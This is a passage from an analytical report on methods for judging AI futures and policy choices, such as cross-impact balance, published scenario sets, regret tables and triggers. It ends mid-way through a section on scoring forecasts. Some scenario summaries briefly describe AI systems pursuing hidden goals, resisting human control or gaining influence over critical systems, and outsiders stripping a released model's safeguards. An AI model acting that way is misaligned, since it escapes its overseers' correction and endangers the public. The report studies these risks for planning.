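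Finally, they attach indicators so that readers can tell which future is approaching. The Centre estimated two for each scenario: the computing used in the year's largest training run, and the best score on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks. Indicators are most useful if they distinguish the scenarios early, and these may not. The Centre assumed that the computing used in the largest run would grow 2.5-fold a year in its slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in its fastest. After one year, the two would differ by only 40 percent, which outsiders could easily miss when estimating the size of a secret training run. RE-Bench will also stop being informative once AI has mastered its tasks. Scenarios covering a longer period would need indicators that change more slowly, such as the share of national income that goes to wages.

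### Two axes or many

The simplest way to combine factors is to use only two. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines the pace of AI progress with how well workers are prepared for it. Each factor has two values, which gives four futures for 2030. In "Supercharged Progress", for instance, AI advances rapidly and most workers can use it. Four futures are easy to remember, and since the set includes every combination, nobody has to decide which to leave out. But rapid progress with well-prepared workers could mean that thousands of firms share the gains or that three firms take nearly all of them. The method treats these as the same future, although they would probably develop very differently after 2030.

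Morphological analysis can handle more factors. The builders compare the factors' possible values in pairs and remove every combination that contains an incompatible pair. The UK Government Office for Science used a version of this in 2023 to build the government's first set of scenarios, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, with help from more than 70 experts. Five factors with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Checking the pairs cut these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

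Checking combinations for consistency gives the scenario builders a lot of power over which futures are considered. With nine yes-or-no factors, ruling out one pair of values removes 128 of the 512 combinations, so one mistaken judgement can exclude a quarter of the possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise give AI enough priority. But governments might also race because AI is useful for weapons or spying.

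Another of the Centre's rules excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, do not lead to large-scale misuse. The Centre accepted that such futures could happen, but it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small. A ministry using the set to decide whether to restrict these models would therefore find no scenario in which powerful ones do not lead to large-scale misuse. The settings that the Centre lists for this rule also describe the opposite case, so nobody could repeat the filtering from its account alone.

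Critics of scenarios often object that the people who build them choose the range of futures and can leave out any they find unwelcome or dull. The Centre's rule supports this objection. Publishing the rules helps, because critics can then restore the futures a rule removed. Builders should also list the combinations they consider impossible separately from those they find less interesting. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, favours workshops and role-plays, which could bring in futures that a small team would overlook.

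### Cross-impact balance

Morphological analysis treats two developments as either compatible or incompatible. Cross-impact balance also records how strongly one promotes or hinders the other. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains the method, which dates from 2001. Experts score the effect of each value of a factor on each value of the others, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). They then take one combination at a time and add up the scores that act on each factor. The combination is self-consistent if no factor has an alternative value with a higher total. In symbols, this must hold for every factor j and every alternative value l:

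Σ C(zᵢ → zⱼ) ≥ Σ C(zᵢ → l)

- zᵢ and zⱼ are the values of factors i and j in the combination.
- C is the score for the effect of one value on another.
- Σ adds up the scores from all the other factors i.

This example concerns the world in 2060 and has three factors with two values each. All the scores are invented. Each score shows how far the development in its row promotes the one in its column, and the opposite development gets the opposite score.

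| If this is true (invented scores) | AI does most paid work | A few people own most AI | Government answers to voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most paid work | – | +2 | −1 |
| People do most paid work | – | −1 | +1 |
| A few people own most AI | +1 | – | −2 |
| Many people own AI | 0 | – | +2 |
| Government answers to voters | −1 | −3 | – |
| Government ignores voters | +1 | +2 | – |

The −3, for instance, reflects a judgement that voters would demand taxes and competition laws that spread ownership more widely. The −1 above the −2 in the last column reflects the worry that a government that needed people's work less would listen to them less.

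Three factors with two values each can combine in eight ways. A positive total favours the development named at the top of the column, a negative total favours its opposite, and zero allows either.

| Most work | Owners of AI | Government answers to voters? | Total for AI doing most work | Total for few owners | Total for answering to voters | Self-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Few | Yes | 0 | −1 | −3 | No |
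| AI | Few | No | +2 | +4 | −3 | **Yes** |
| AI | Many | Yes | −1 | −1 | +1 | No |
| AI | Many | No | +1 | +4 | +1 | No |
| People | Few | Yes | 0 | −4 | −1 | No |
| People | Few | No | +2 | +1 | −1 | No |
| People | Many | Yes | −1 | −4 | +3 | **Yes** |
| People | Many | No | +1 | +1 | +3 | No |

In the first row, AI does most of the work, a few people own it and the government answers to voters. The total for that kind of government is −1 − 2 = −3. A government that ignores voters scores higher, which contradicts the row. Only two combinations have no such contradiction. In one, AI does most of the work, a few people own it and the government ignores voters. In the other, people do most of the work, many people own AI and the government answers to voters.

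The method can also show where an unstable combination might lead. In the sixth row, people still do most of the work, but a few people own the AI and the government ignores voters. Only the first factor conflicts with its total, and changing that factor produces the future in the second row.

The result can depend on a single score. The third row describes a future that many people might hope for, in which AI does most of the work, ownership is widespread and the government is accountable. It fails only because of the judgement that voters would slow automation (−1). If voters had no effect on automation, that score would be 0 and this future would be self-consistent, along with the other two. Builders should therefore vary the scores the experts disagree on and report which futures become self-consistent or stop being so.

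The benefits grow with the number of factors, because people find it hard to follow many influences at once. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five acquaintances who may each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are self-consistent. In both, two of the acquaintances share an opinion although neither directly influences the other.

Researchers have also used cross-impact balance to check scenarios that others wrote by intuition. When they applied it to a set of climate scenarios from 2000, they found that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set included too few futures with very carbon-intensive growth. This is good evidence that experts can overlook important futures even in a large and careful project. None of the main sets of AI scenarios has used the method. It is typically applied to energy, climate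 and sustainability, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from ZIRIUS, the German institute that developed it.

Cross-impact analysis depends on judgement. *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* lists common criticisms of such methods, including bias, the time they take, a reliance on few experts and inconsistent scoring. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that these methods also describe end states rather than the events that lead to them. Their own program searches for sequences of events that obey stated rules throughout. In a simplified version of the Shell case, an oil embargo can last only while the producers remain united, so the program rejects any sequence in which they split up and the embargo continues.

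### The main current sets

The Government Office for Science published its updated set in June 2026. It scores six critical uncertainties from 1 to 5: AI's capability, access to it, its security, its adoption, job displacement and global cooperation. The five scenarios are:

- Slow Burn: progress slows, people give AI limited autonomy, and most harms stay contained.
- Open Frontier: progress also slows, but open-weight models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, and misuse spreads.
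- Augmented Growth: AI can do most tasks that a remote worker could, but people stay involved and many new jobs appear.
- Transformation Economy: AI has similar abilities but displaces large numbers of office workers, while most of the profits go overseas.
- Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some systems pursue hidden goals.

The most informative comparisons are between scenarios with similarly capable AI. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but Slow Burn scores 4 on security and Open Frontier scores 2. The difference comes mostly from who has access to AI and how well defences keep up, and a forecast of capability alone would leave out both.

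Six factors with five levels each give 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios can cover only a small part of the range. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be used more, though it accepts that law or public mistrust could prevent this. As a result, none of the five scenarios describes a future in which AI becomes extremely capable and people largely refuse to use it.

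The OECD's set is narrower. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) considers only what AI will be able to do. The team reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended past trends, then scored nine groups of abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. In the four trajectories, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has two variations, such as a "forgetful" AI in the third that does professional work well but cannot keep learning. The OECD says this work contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which required estimates of capability. Using the trajectories to study jobs or political power would require adding social factors.

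The two sets also differ on the lowest plausible outcome. In the OECD's first trajectory, AI stays roughly as it was in October 2025, when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. In the British set, even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. Models have improved well beyond their October 2025 level, so a stall is still possible but would leave AI more capable than the OECD's first trajectory assumes. Even the British minimum, at which AI cannot drive scientific breakthroughs on its own, looks too low for mathematics.

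The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five longer scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. In Plateau, the endings depend on one very large training run in 2027 by the imaginary company FrontierAI. If the run disappoints, investment collapses, but cheap and useful AI spreads to phones and laptops. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. By that December, outsiders have removed the model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Branches like this show readers when a decision would matter most, which here is before the rival releases its model.

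### One detailed storyline

*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a single story almost month by month. A leading American company automates its own research, and by the end of 2027 its AI far surpasses people. In one ending the company races ahead and humanity loses control of the AI, while in the other the company slows down and keeps control.

The researchers wrote the story one period at a time, each time asking what would plausibly happen next. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Separate forecasts supported parts of the plot. According to the Centre for Future Generations, one projected that the leading company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year.

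A common objection to scenarios is that vivid stories seem more likely than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher estimate, although two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

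*AI 2027* contains far more than two events. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has only a 12 percent chance of coming true. The researchers said at the time that their median date for AGI was somewhat later than the one in the story, but readers tend to remember the story without the warning. Avin similarly argues that fiction can anchor people to extreme futures and draw attention away from more nuanced ones.

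But the detail also makes a story easier to check. A critic can compare a story that gives dates with events and say where it went wrong, which is almost impossible with a vague claim that AI will transform society soon. Assessors can keep this benefit and limit the distortion by publishing several equally detailed stories with different outcomes and stating which steps each one depends on.

| Set | What varies | Futures | Horizon | Probabilities |
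|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Six factors, from AI's capability to global cooperation | 5 | 2030, with a brief outlook to 2040 | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | AI's abilities | 4, plus 8 variations | 2030 | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no factors, mostly about AI development and geopolitics | 5, with two endings each | Up to 2032 | None |
| *AI 2027* | A decision near the end of one story | 1, with two endings | In detail to late 2027 | Separate forecasts for some milestones |

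None of the three multi-scenario sets gives probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues consider AI's future too uncertain to assign any, while the Centre for Future Generations wanted readers to focus on each possible future and the decisions that could lead to it. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as out of scope. Without probabilities, readers may treat all the scenarios as equally likely, or assume that the most vivid one is the likeliest. A complete scenario is too specific for a useful probability, but a panel could estimate the chance of a broader outcome, such as AI progress slowing before 2030. The estimate should be a wide range, since the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress.

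All four projects include a future in which AI progress accelerates sharply, but this agreement is weak evidence that such a future is plausible, because the projects were not fully independent. Two members of the AI Futures Project commented on the Centre's drafts. So did Hobbs and Docherty, who also consulted a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped develop the British set of scenarios.

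### What scenarios for 2030 can say about later decades

A set of scenarios that ends in 2030 covers only about four years, which is too short to show whether an effect lasts. The British outlook to 2040 shows how the same 2030 could lead to very different results ten years later. After the Slow Burn scenario, organisations might learn to use AI well, which would raise both growth and job losses. The obstacles might instead remain, and AI's economic legacy might be modest, like that of computers in the 1990s. Or a sudden breakthrough might catch institutions unprepared.

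Such scenario sets are most useful for long-term assessment when they describe conditions that would be hard to reverse. In Open Frontier, many countries come to depend on Chinese AI for their infrastructure. In Take-Off, AI systems that resist human control already have significant influence over critical systems. For each condition, an assessor can work out who would want to reverse it, whether they would have the power to, and how that power might change. The stock market fall in Slow Burn matters less because markets have mostly recovered by 2030.

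Builders could also link two sets of scenarios, using each future for 2030 as the starting point for several futures in 2060. Five scenarios with five continuations each would give 25 paths, too many to write out in full, so builders would need a method such as cross-impact balance to select a few. The later set should also use different factors. Which company has the best model may be decisive in 2030 but irrelevant by 2060, while ownership and the accountability of governments would still matter.

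### A common set, as in climate research

Climate researchers look much further ahead with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five descriptions of how the world might develop up to 2100. They describe sustainable growth, a continuation of past trends, rivalry between regions, deep inequality, and rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. The designers started with futures that differed in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to warming, then worked out which social conditions would produce each.

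Every pathway includes projections for variables such as population, education and income. In the original version, the world population in 2100 is about 7 billion in the sustainable pathway and 12.6 billion in the regional rivalry pathway. The basic pathways contain no new climate policies. Modellers add these separately by setting a limit on warming and calculating what it would take to stay within that limit in a given pathway. A team that studies malaria and a team that studies steel can combine their results because they can start from the same population and income projections.

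A similar set of AI scenarios might differ in how hard it is to keep AI under human control and how hard it is to share the gains. Each would need yearly figures that economists and risk researchers could put into their models, such as the share of tasks AI can do, how many firms use it, and the share of income that goes to wages. GATE and the climate model with AI start from different assumptions about AI, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the models themselves.

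Some features of the SSPs would be hard to copy. AI's development is difficult to separate from policy, because export controls, public funding and safety laws affect which systems companies build. The British set leaves out only the UK government's own actions. This is reasonable for a country that does not lead AI development, but an American set that left out American policy would omit one of the main causes of the outcome. There is also no model that can convert concentrated ownership of AI into a probability of dictatorship, as climate models convert emissions into degrees of warming. For political outcomes, a common set of scenarios might have to describe the direction of change and the reasons for it instead of giving numbers.

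AI also changes faster than the SSPs did. Researchers spent most of a decade developing the pathways and bringing them into wide use, but the UK government had to rewrite its AI scenarios within three years. Assessors could therefore split a common set of scenarios in two. The social pathways, covering population, ownership, forms of government and the like, could stay fixed for five or ten years, while a separate set of capability trajectories, like the OECD's, could change every year. Each version would need a number and a date so that researchers could tell which results were comparable.

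### Simulated expert panels

AI could make frequent updates cheaper. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used one language model to simulate a panel of five experts and applied the method to Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society, and Europe and the wider world. They chose 15 factors with three values each, debated how the factors affected one another, and agreed on scores for a cross-impact balance.

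Fifteen factors with three values each allow more than 14 million combinations and require 1,890 scores. A human panel that spent one minute on each score would need over 31 hours. The model also rated its confidence in every score, and a computer varied the less certain scores more widely over 10,000 runs. Another panel of ten simulated stakeholders, including representatives of industry and civil society, chose one of four candidate pathways. Critics can look up the reasons for any score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. Few human workshops allow this.

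The main weakness is that one model plays all five experts. If it is wrong about how voters react to new power lines, all five may share the mistake, however much they argue. The 10,000 runs do not solve this, because they vary the scores around the model's own judgements. If 80 percent of the runs reached net-zero emissions, the chance of reaching it would not necessarily be 80 percent. SaferAI's researchers also found that language models' estimates of cyberattack risk showed less uncertainty than human experts' estimates.

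Self-consistency does not guarantee a believable story either, as Ross and Ross acknowledge. In the pathway the panel chose, strict climate policy arrives in 2045 because of a random change the method allows between periods. A reader would want to know which government introduced the policy and why it did so then. Asking a language model to write the whole story would not reliably help, because such narratives read smoothly but often lose consistency, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note.

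Using simulated panels to study AI's own future would raise a further difficulty, because the companies that train the models have a financial interest in which futures look plausible. Assessors could give the same factors to human experts and to models from several developers, then compare which combinations each panel keeps. Until someone does this, simulated panels are better used to propose futures that human experts have missed than to decide which ones to discard.

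## Turning judgements, models and scenarios into decisions

A government can have good scenarios, surveys and models and still not know what to do. For example, a labour ministry might have to decide this year how to prepare for a lasting loss of white-collar work, even though its experts disagree about how likely that is and its economic models give different estimates of how fast it could happen.

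### Combining results without a single forecast

Averaging the results of different methods, like averaging experts' forecasts, may produce a figure that nobody believes. If one model predicts growth of 20 percent a year and another predicts 2 percent, neither gives any reason to expect 11 percent.

Each method can instead inform a different part of the decision. Scenarios describe the futures against which the ministry tests its policies. Models estimate incomes and tax revenue in each future, and experts give a range of probabilities for the futures. Monitoring shows which future is getting closer. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how many office workers would still be out of work after two years with and without government wage insurance.

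### Expected value, regret and robustness

Suppose the ministry is considering three policies:

- Wait: keep the existing programmes and pass new laws only if large losses appear.
- Prepare: write the laws and build the payment systems for wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs, but start paying only if losses grow.
- Commit: start a full scheme of income support and retraining now.

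All the payoffs in this table are invented. Zero is today's level of welfare, and each payoff includes the cost of the policy and the harm it fails to prevent. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how far the payoff falls short of the best one in that scenario.

| Policy (invented payoffs) | Little lasting loss | Gradual loss | Rapid loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | −40 (20) | −200 (160) | 160 |
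| Prepare | −20 (20) | −20 (0) | −100 (60) | **60** |
| Commit | −80 (80) | −30 (10) | −40 (0) | 80 |

Expected value is the average payoff, weighted by the probability of each scenario. If the experts give little loss an 80 percent chance, gradual loss 15 percent and rapid loss 5 percent, the expected value of waiting is:

0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × (−40) + 0.05 × (−200) = −16

Waiting scores higher than preparing (−24) or committing (−70.5), so the ministry should wait. If it wants to minimize its maximum regret instead, it should prepare, because its regret then cannot exceed 60.

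A robust policy performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The ministry therefore has to say which outcomes it would accept. If it would accept nothing worse than −120, waiting would fail and the other two policies would pass. A ministry that cared only about the worst possible outcome would commit, because its worst outcome would then be −80 rather than −100 or lower.

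Expected value and regret give different answers here because expected value gives rapid loss a weight of only 5 percent, while the regret rule ignores probability and would recommend preparing even if rapid loss had a one-in-a-million chance. The regret rule can also change its answer when somebody adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth policy, a large universal payment funded by taxes on AI, scored −150, −60 and +20 in the three scenarios. Its good result under rapid loss would raise the maximum regret from preparing to 120, and the rule would then favour committing, whose maximum regret would still be 80.

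Expected value has the opposite weakness, since it relies on the 5 percent, which may be little more than a guess. The ministry can reduce this problem by working out which probabilities would change its choice. If the chance of gradual loss stays at 15 percent, preparing becomes better than waiting once the chance of rapid loss exceeds about 12 percent, and committing becomes the best choice only above about 44 percent. If the experts' estimates of rapid loss range from 5 to 30 percent, their disagreement affects whether to wait or prepare, but none of the estimates is high enough to justify committing.

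### What evidence would fill each cell

| Policy | Little lasting loss | Gradual loss | Rapid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Monitoring: how soon people who lose exposed jobs regain their former pay | Monitoring: long-run earnings after past shocks, such as the surge in Chinese imports | Models: tax revenue if AI does most office work. Experts: how long emergency laws would take |
| Prepare | Monitoring: what similar payment systems have cost to build and maintain | Monitoring: results from trials of wage insurance | Models: the cost of paying millions of people. Experts: whether officials would start in time |
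| Commit | Monitoring: what retraining has achieved in ordinary times | Monitoring: which retrained workers keep their new jobs | Models: how much extra output could pay for the scheme. Experts: which jobs would remain |

The evidence is strongest for little loss, which most resembles the present, and weakest for rapid loss, partly because growth models such as GATE do not include wages. The ministry should therefore use a range of scores in the rapid-loss column. If waiting scored −300 under rapid loss instead of −200, preparing would become the better choice when the probability of rapid loss reached about 6 percent, rather than 12.

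Payoffs judged to be small losses could be biased too. Sarma and colleagues point out that the losses from preparing too much are spread out and easy to underestimate. A government's failure to prepare for mass unemployment would be obvious, but nobody can count the inventions that a badly designed rule prevented. They also warn that fear of a terrible outcome can justify almost any amount of spending.

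### Actions now, actions in reserve and triggers

The ministry can make the decision in stages. In adaptive planning, a government takes some actions now, holds others in reserve, and agrees on triggers, the observable events or thresholds that will make it revise the plan. Dutch flood managers and American defence planners already plan this way.

The actions worth taking now are those that help in most scenarios or take a long time to complete. Sarma and colleagues note that extra unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that workers can carry between jobs require years of legislative and administrative work. If a payment system takes three years to build and mass job losses could happen in two, waiting for job losses before building it would be too late. In that case, the ministry should build the system now and hold only the payments in reserve. Payments might start when,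 for example, half of the people who lost jobs exposed to AI still earn at least a fifth less 18 months later.

Different kinds of policy need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale. They would base job policies on observed changes in employment, wages and productivity. They would keep funding research and training whatever the forecasts, but they accept that job losses could come too suddenly for retraining to help.

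They also propose two triggers for reassessing how soon advanced AI might arrive. One is AI that can complete without help software projects that last several weeks. The other is AI that substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. Either would call into question plans that assume slow progress.

Sarma and colleagues advise against letting such indicators trigger action automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, and people dispute their importance when AI crosses them. But a trigger that leads only to a discussion is easy to ignore. A government could avoid both problems by naming the minister who must respond, setting a deadline, and requiring published reasons if the minister decides not to act.

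### Whether AI has reached the triggers

AI has arguably reached the software trigger for some projects. Preliminary results from a joint project by METR and Epoch AI, described in 4o4 AI's *MirrorCode*, suggest that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. But AI performs best when a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

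AI is also less reliable in everyday work than on its most impressive projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, it estimates 35 percent. The RAND review does not specify how often AI has to succeed or which projects count, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether AI has reached this trigger.

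The published evidence does not show that AI has reached the research trigger. The most relevant study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the company let METR examine internal data and interview staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts AI's share of the acceleration at about 80 percent. People remained in control of the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

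Other figures are just as easy to misread. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* in June 2026, and Anthropic's later securities filing put the share above 90 percent for September. But research also involves deciding what to try and interpreting the results. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the pace of progress rose far less.

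Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts this but says publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

Even reviewers with access may not settle whether AI has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

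The evidence is strong enough to justify a reassessment now, which costs little. The labour ministry would ask its experts again how likely rapid loss is. If their central estimate rose from 5 to 15 percent, preparing would have the highest expected value as well as the smallest maximum regret.

### Working out what a government must be able to do

Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic as the top threat from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a paper from August, conclude that governments should prepare abilities that are useful in many crises instead of trying to predict the likeliest one. Their method has four steps:

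1. Build a library of scenarios. They chose four kinds of crisis: concentration of power, loss of control, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. For each kind they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.
2. List capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. They listed 65.
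3. Rate each capability in each scenario. The raters judge whether the government would need it, could improvise it in time and could manage without it, then score its effectiveness and side effects.
4. Choose a decision rule and see which capabilities it favours. The "no-regret" rule, for instance, counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing severe harm. Unlike the regret calculation for the labour ministry, it does not compare options with the best one available.

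In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule, so a government might be able to start on them before agreeing how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, cutting off deployed systems ranked highest, qualifying in 32 percent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that had most of them could still fail.

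The researchers also compared their library with the UK government's five scenarios for 2030 and found that every crisis could occur, at least in a weaker form, in two or more of them. They conclude that the government cannot dismiss the crises as outside the futures it already considers possible. That is fair, but it does not mean that every capability is worth buying in all five scenarios. Most of the crises did not fit Slow Burn, in which AI progress slows, and the library as a whole was closer to Take-Off. This is partly because the researchers chose the more severe scenario when several fitted the same combination.

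The mix of scenarios in a library acts as a hidden set of probabilities, because threats that appear more often get more weight. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used were about terrorism, which skewed the capabilities they listed. Rating all 65 capabilities would also take thousands of judgements. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not set triggers for action, so it can show what a government should be able to do but not when to pay for it.

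They preferred crises with a clear beginning, and a slow loss of office work would not have one. A labour ministry could still use the method by adding scenarios in which jobs disappear at different speeds and rating capabilities such as paying a million newly unemployed people within a month. If that capability proved necessary in most scenarios and impossible to improvise, the case for preparing it would be stronger.

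### The case against relying on probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust policy built on probabilities that nobody can measure. Their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society but can remain under human control. The transformation will take decades, they argue, because companies have to turn new methods into products and organisations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

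Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some probabilities have a sound basis. Insurers can count past car accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. Neither method works for AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. It may also be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might stop some criminals, but if everyone depended on the same few models, one flaw could expose them all.

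They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of breaking that principle.

They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Much of their programme concerns resilience, which means reducing the damage from shocks whatever their cause. Resilience measures include protecting the free press, fair labour markets and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts in government, and creating early-warning systems. They would also cautiously promote competition and open models, though they accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one appeared.

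Their criticism applies most strongly to precise probabilities of catastrophe. It is weaker for job losses, since past waves of automation and trade provide some evidence. A government also cannot avoid judging likelihoods, because money spent on wage insurance is not available for hospitals, and including rapid job loss in a regret table gives that scenario great influence. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement when they describe their view as the "median outcome". A ministry can meet much of their objection by reporting the probability at which its choice would change, such as the 12 percent in the example, instead of claiming to know the true probability.

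People who expect faster change dispute the comparison with earlier technologies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites METR's findings of doubled progress and no clear bottlenecks, and says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that their conclusion holds however fast AI methods improve, because most benefits and risks come from using AI, not from developing it. This is a good answer for today's tools, but it would be weaker for AI that could learn a firm's procedures as a new employee does, because firms would need to redesign less of their work. Laws and wary customers would still slow its use.

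For now, evidence from inside AI companies somewhat supports the slower view. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that AI at OpenAI and Google handles much shorter tasks than influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

Other critics accept that AI will change jobs slowly but not that it is a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

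The journalist Derek Thompson also agrees about jobs, but he thinks cyber and biological risks could justify stopping companies from releasing dangerous models. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends instead on defenders keeping up. They argue that bans would delay access to dangerous capabilities by only a few months, because openly available models are close behind the best ones, and that governments would need ever stricter controls to keep the bans in place. However, they accept that a short delay could give defenders time to prepare, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

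Forecasts of AI's effects differ more than recommendations about what to do first. *Radical Optionality*, a policy paper, assumes a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, yet it too recommends building government capacity that suits a wide range of futures. Those who expect AI to be a normal technology and those who expect it to be transformative conflict most over open models, because releasing them strengthens defences if the first group is right and could be disastrous if the second is. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise on open models would work. A government deciding whether to allow their release has to judge which future is more likely, or which mistake would be worse.

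### One framework or several

A single framework would make results easier to compare, but everyone who used it would share its mistakes. If it relied on a growth model without wages, every ministry that used it could miss the same effect on workers. Sarma and colleagues want funders to support a wider range of methods and to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have several regulators than put one in charge of everything.

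Suppose a finance ministry decides to wait, a labour ministry to prepare and a security council to commit. If each used an unrelated framework, with its own scenarios and definition of job loss, nobody could tell why they disagreed. If all three used the payoff table above, it would be clear that they agreed on the consequences but had different rules for choosing. Ministers could then argue about how much risk to accept, which is a political question.

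Several compatible frameworks therefore seem better than one. They would share definitions, starting data and a core set of scenarios, but use different models and decision rules. The main danger is that politicians would pick whichever framework supported what they already wanted to do. A government could limit this by publishing its decision rule and the outcomes it would not accept before anyone fills in the table.

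## Testing an assessment against events

If a government publishes its decision rule in advance, outsiders can see whether it kept to the rule, but not whether the assessment behind the decision was right. When the main claims concern 2060, the people who made them may have retired before anyone can check them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters get feedback slowly and that it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for distant ones. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, adds that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to score, and that reliable measurements of a quantity may stop before a forecast about it comes due.

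### Scoring probabilities

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so it cannot be judged from a single event. If a panel gives each of 50 events a 20 percent chance and 10 happen, its 20 percent forecasts are well calibrated.

The Brier score measures the error in one forecast of a yes-or-no event:

Brier score = (f − x)²

- f is the probability the forecaster gave.
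- x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

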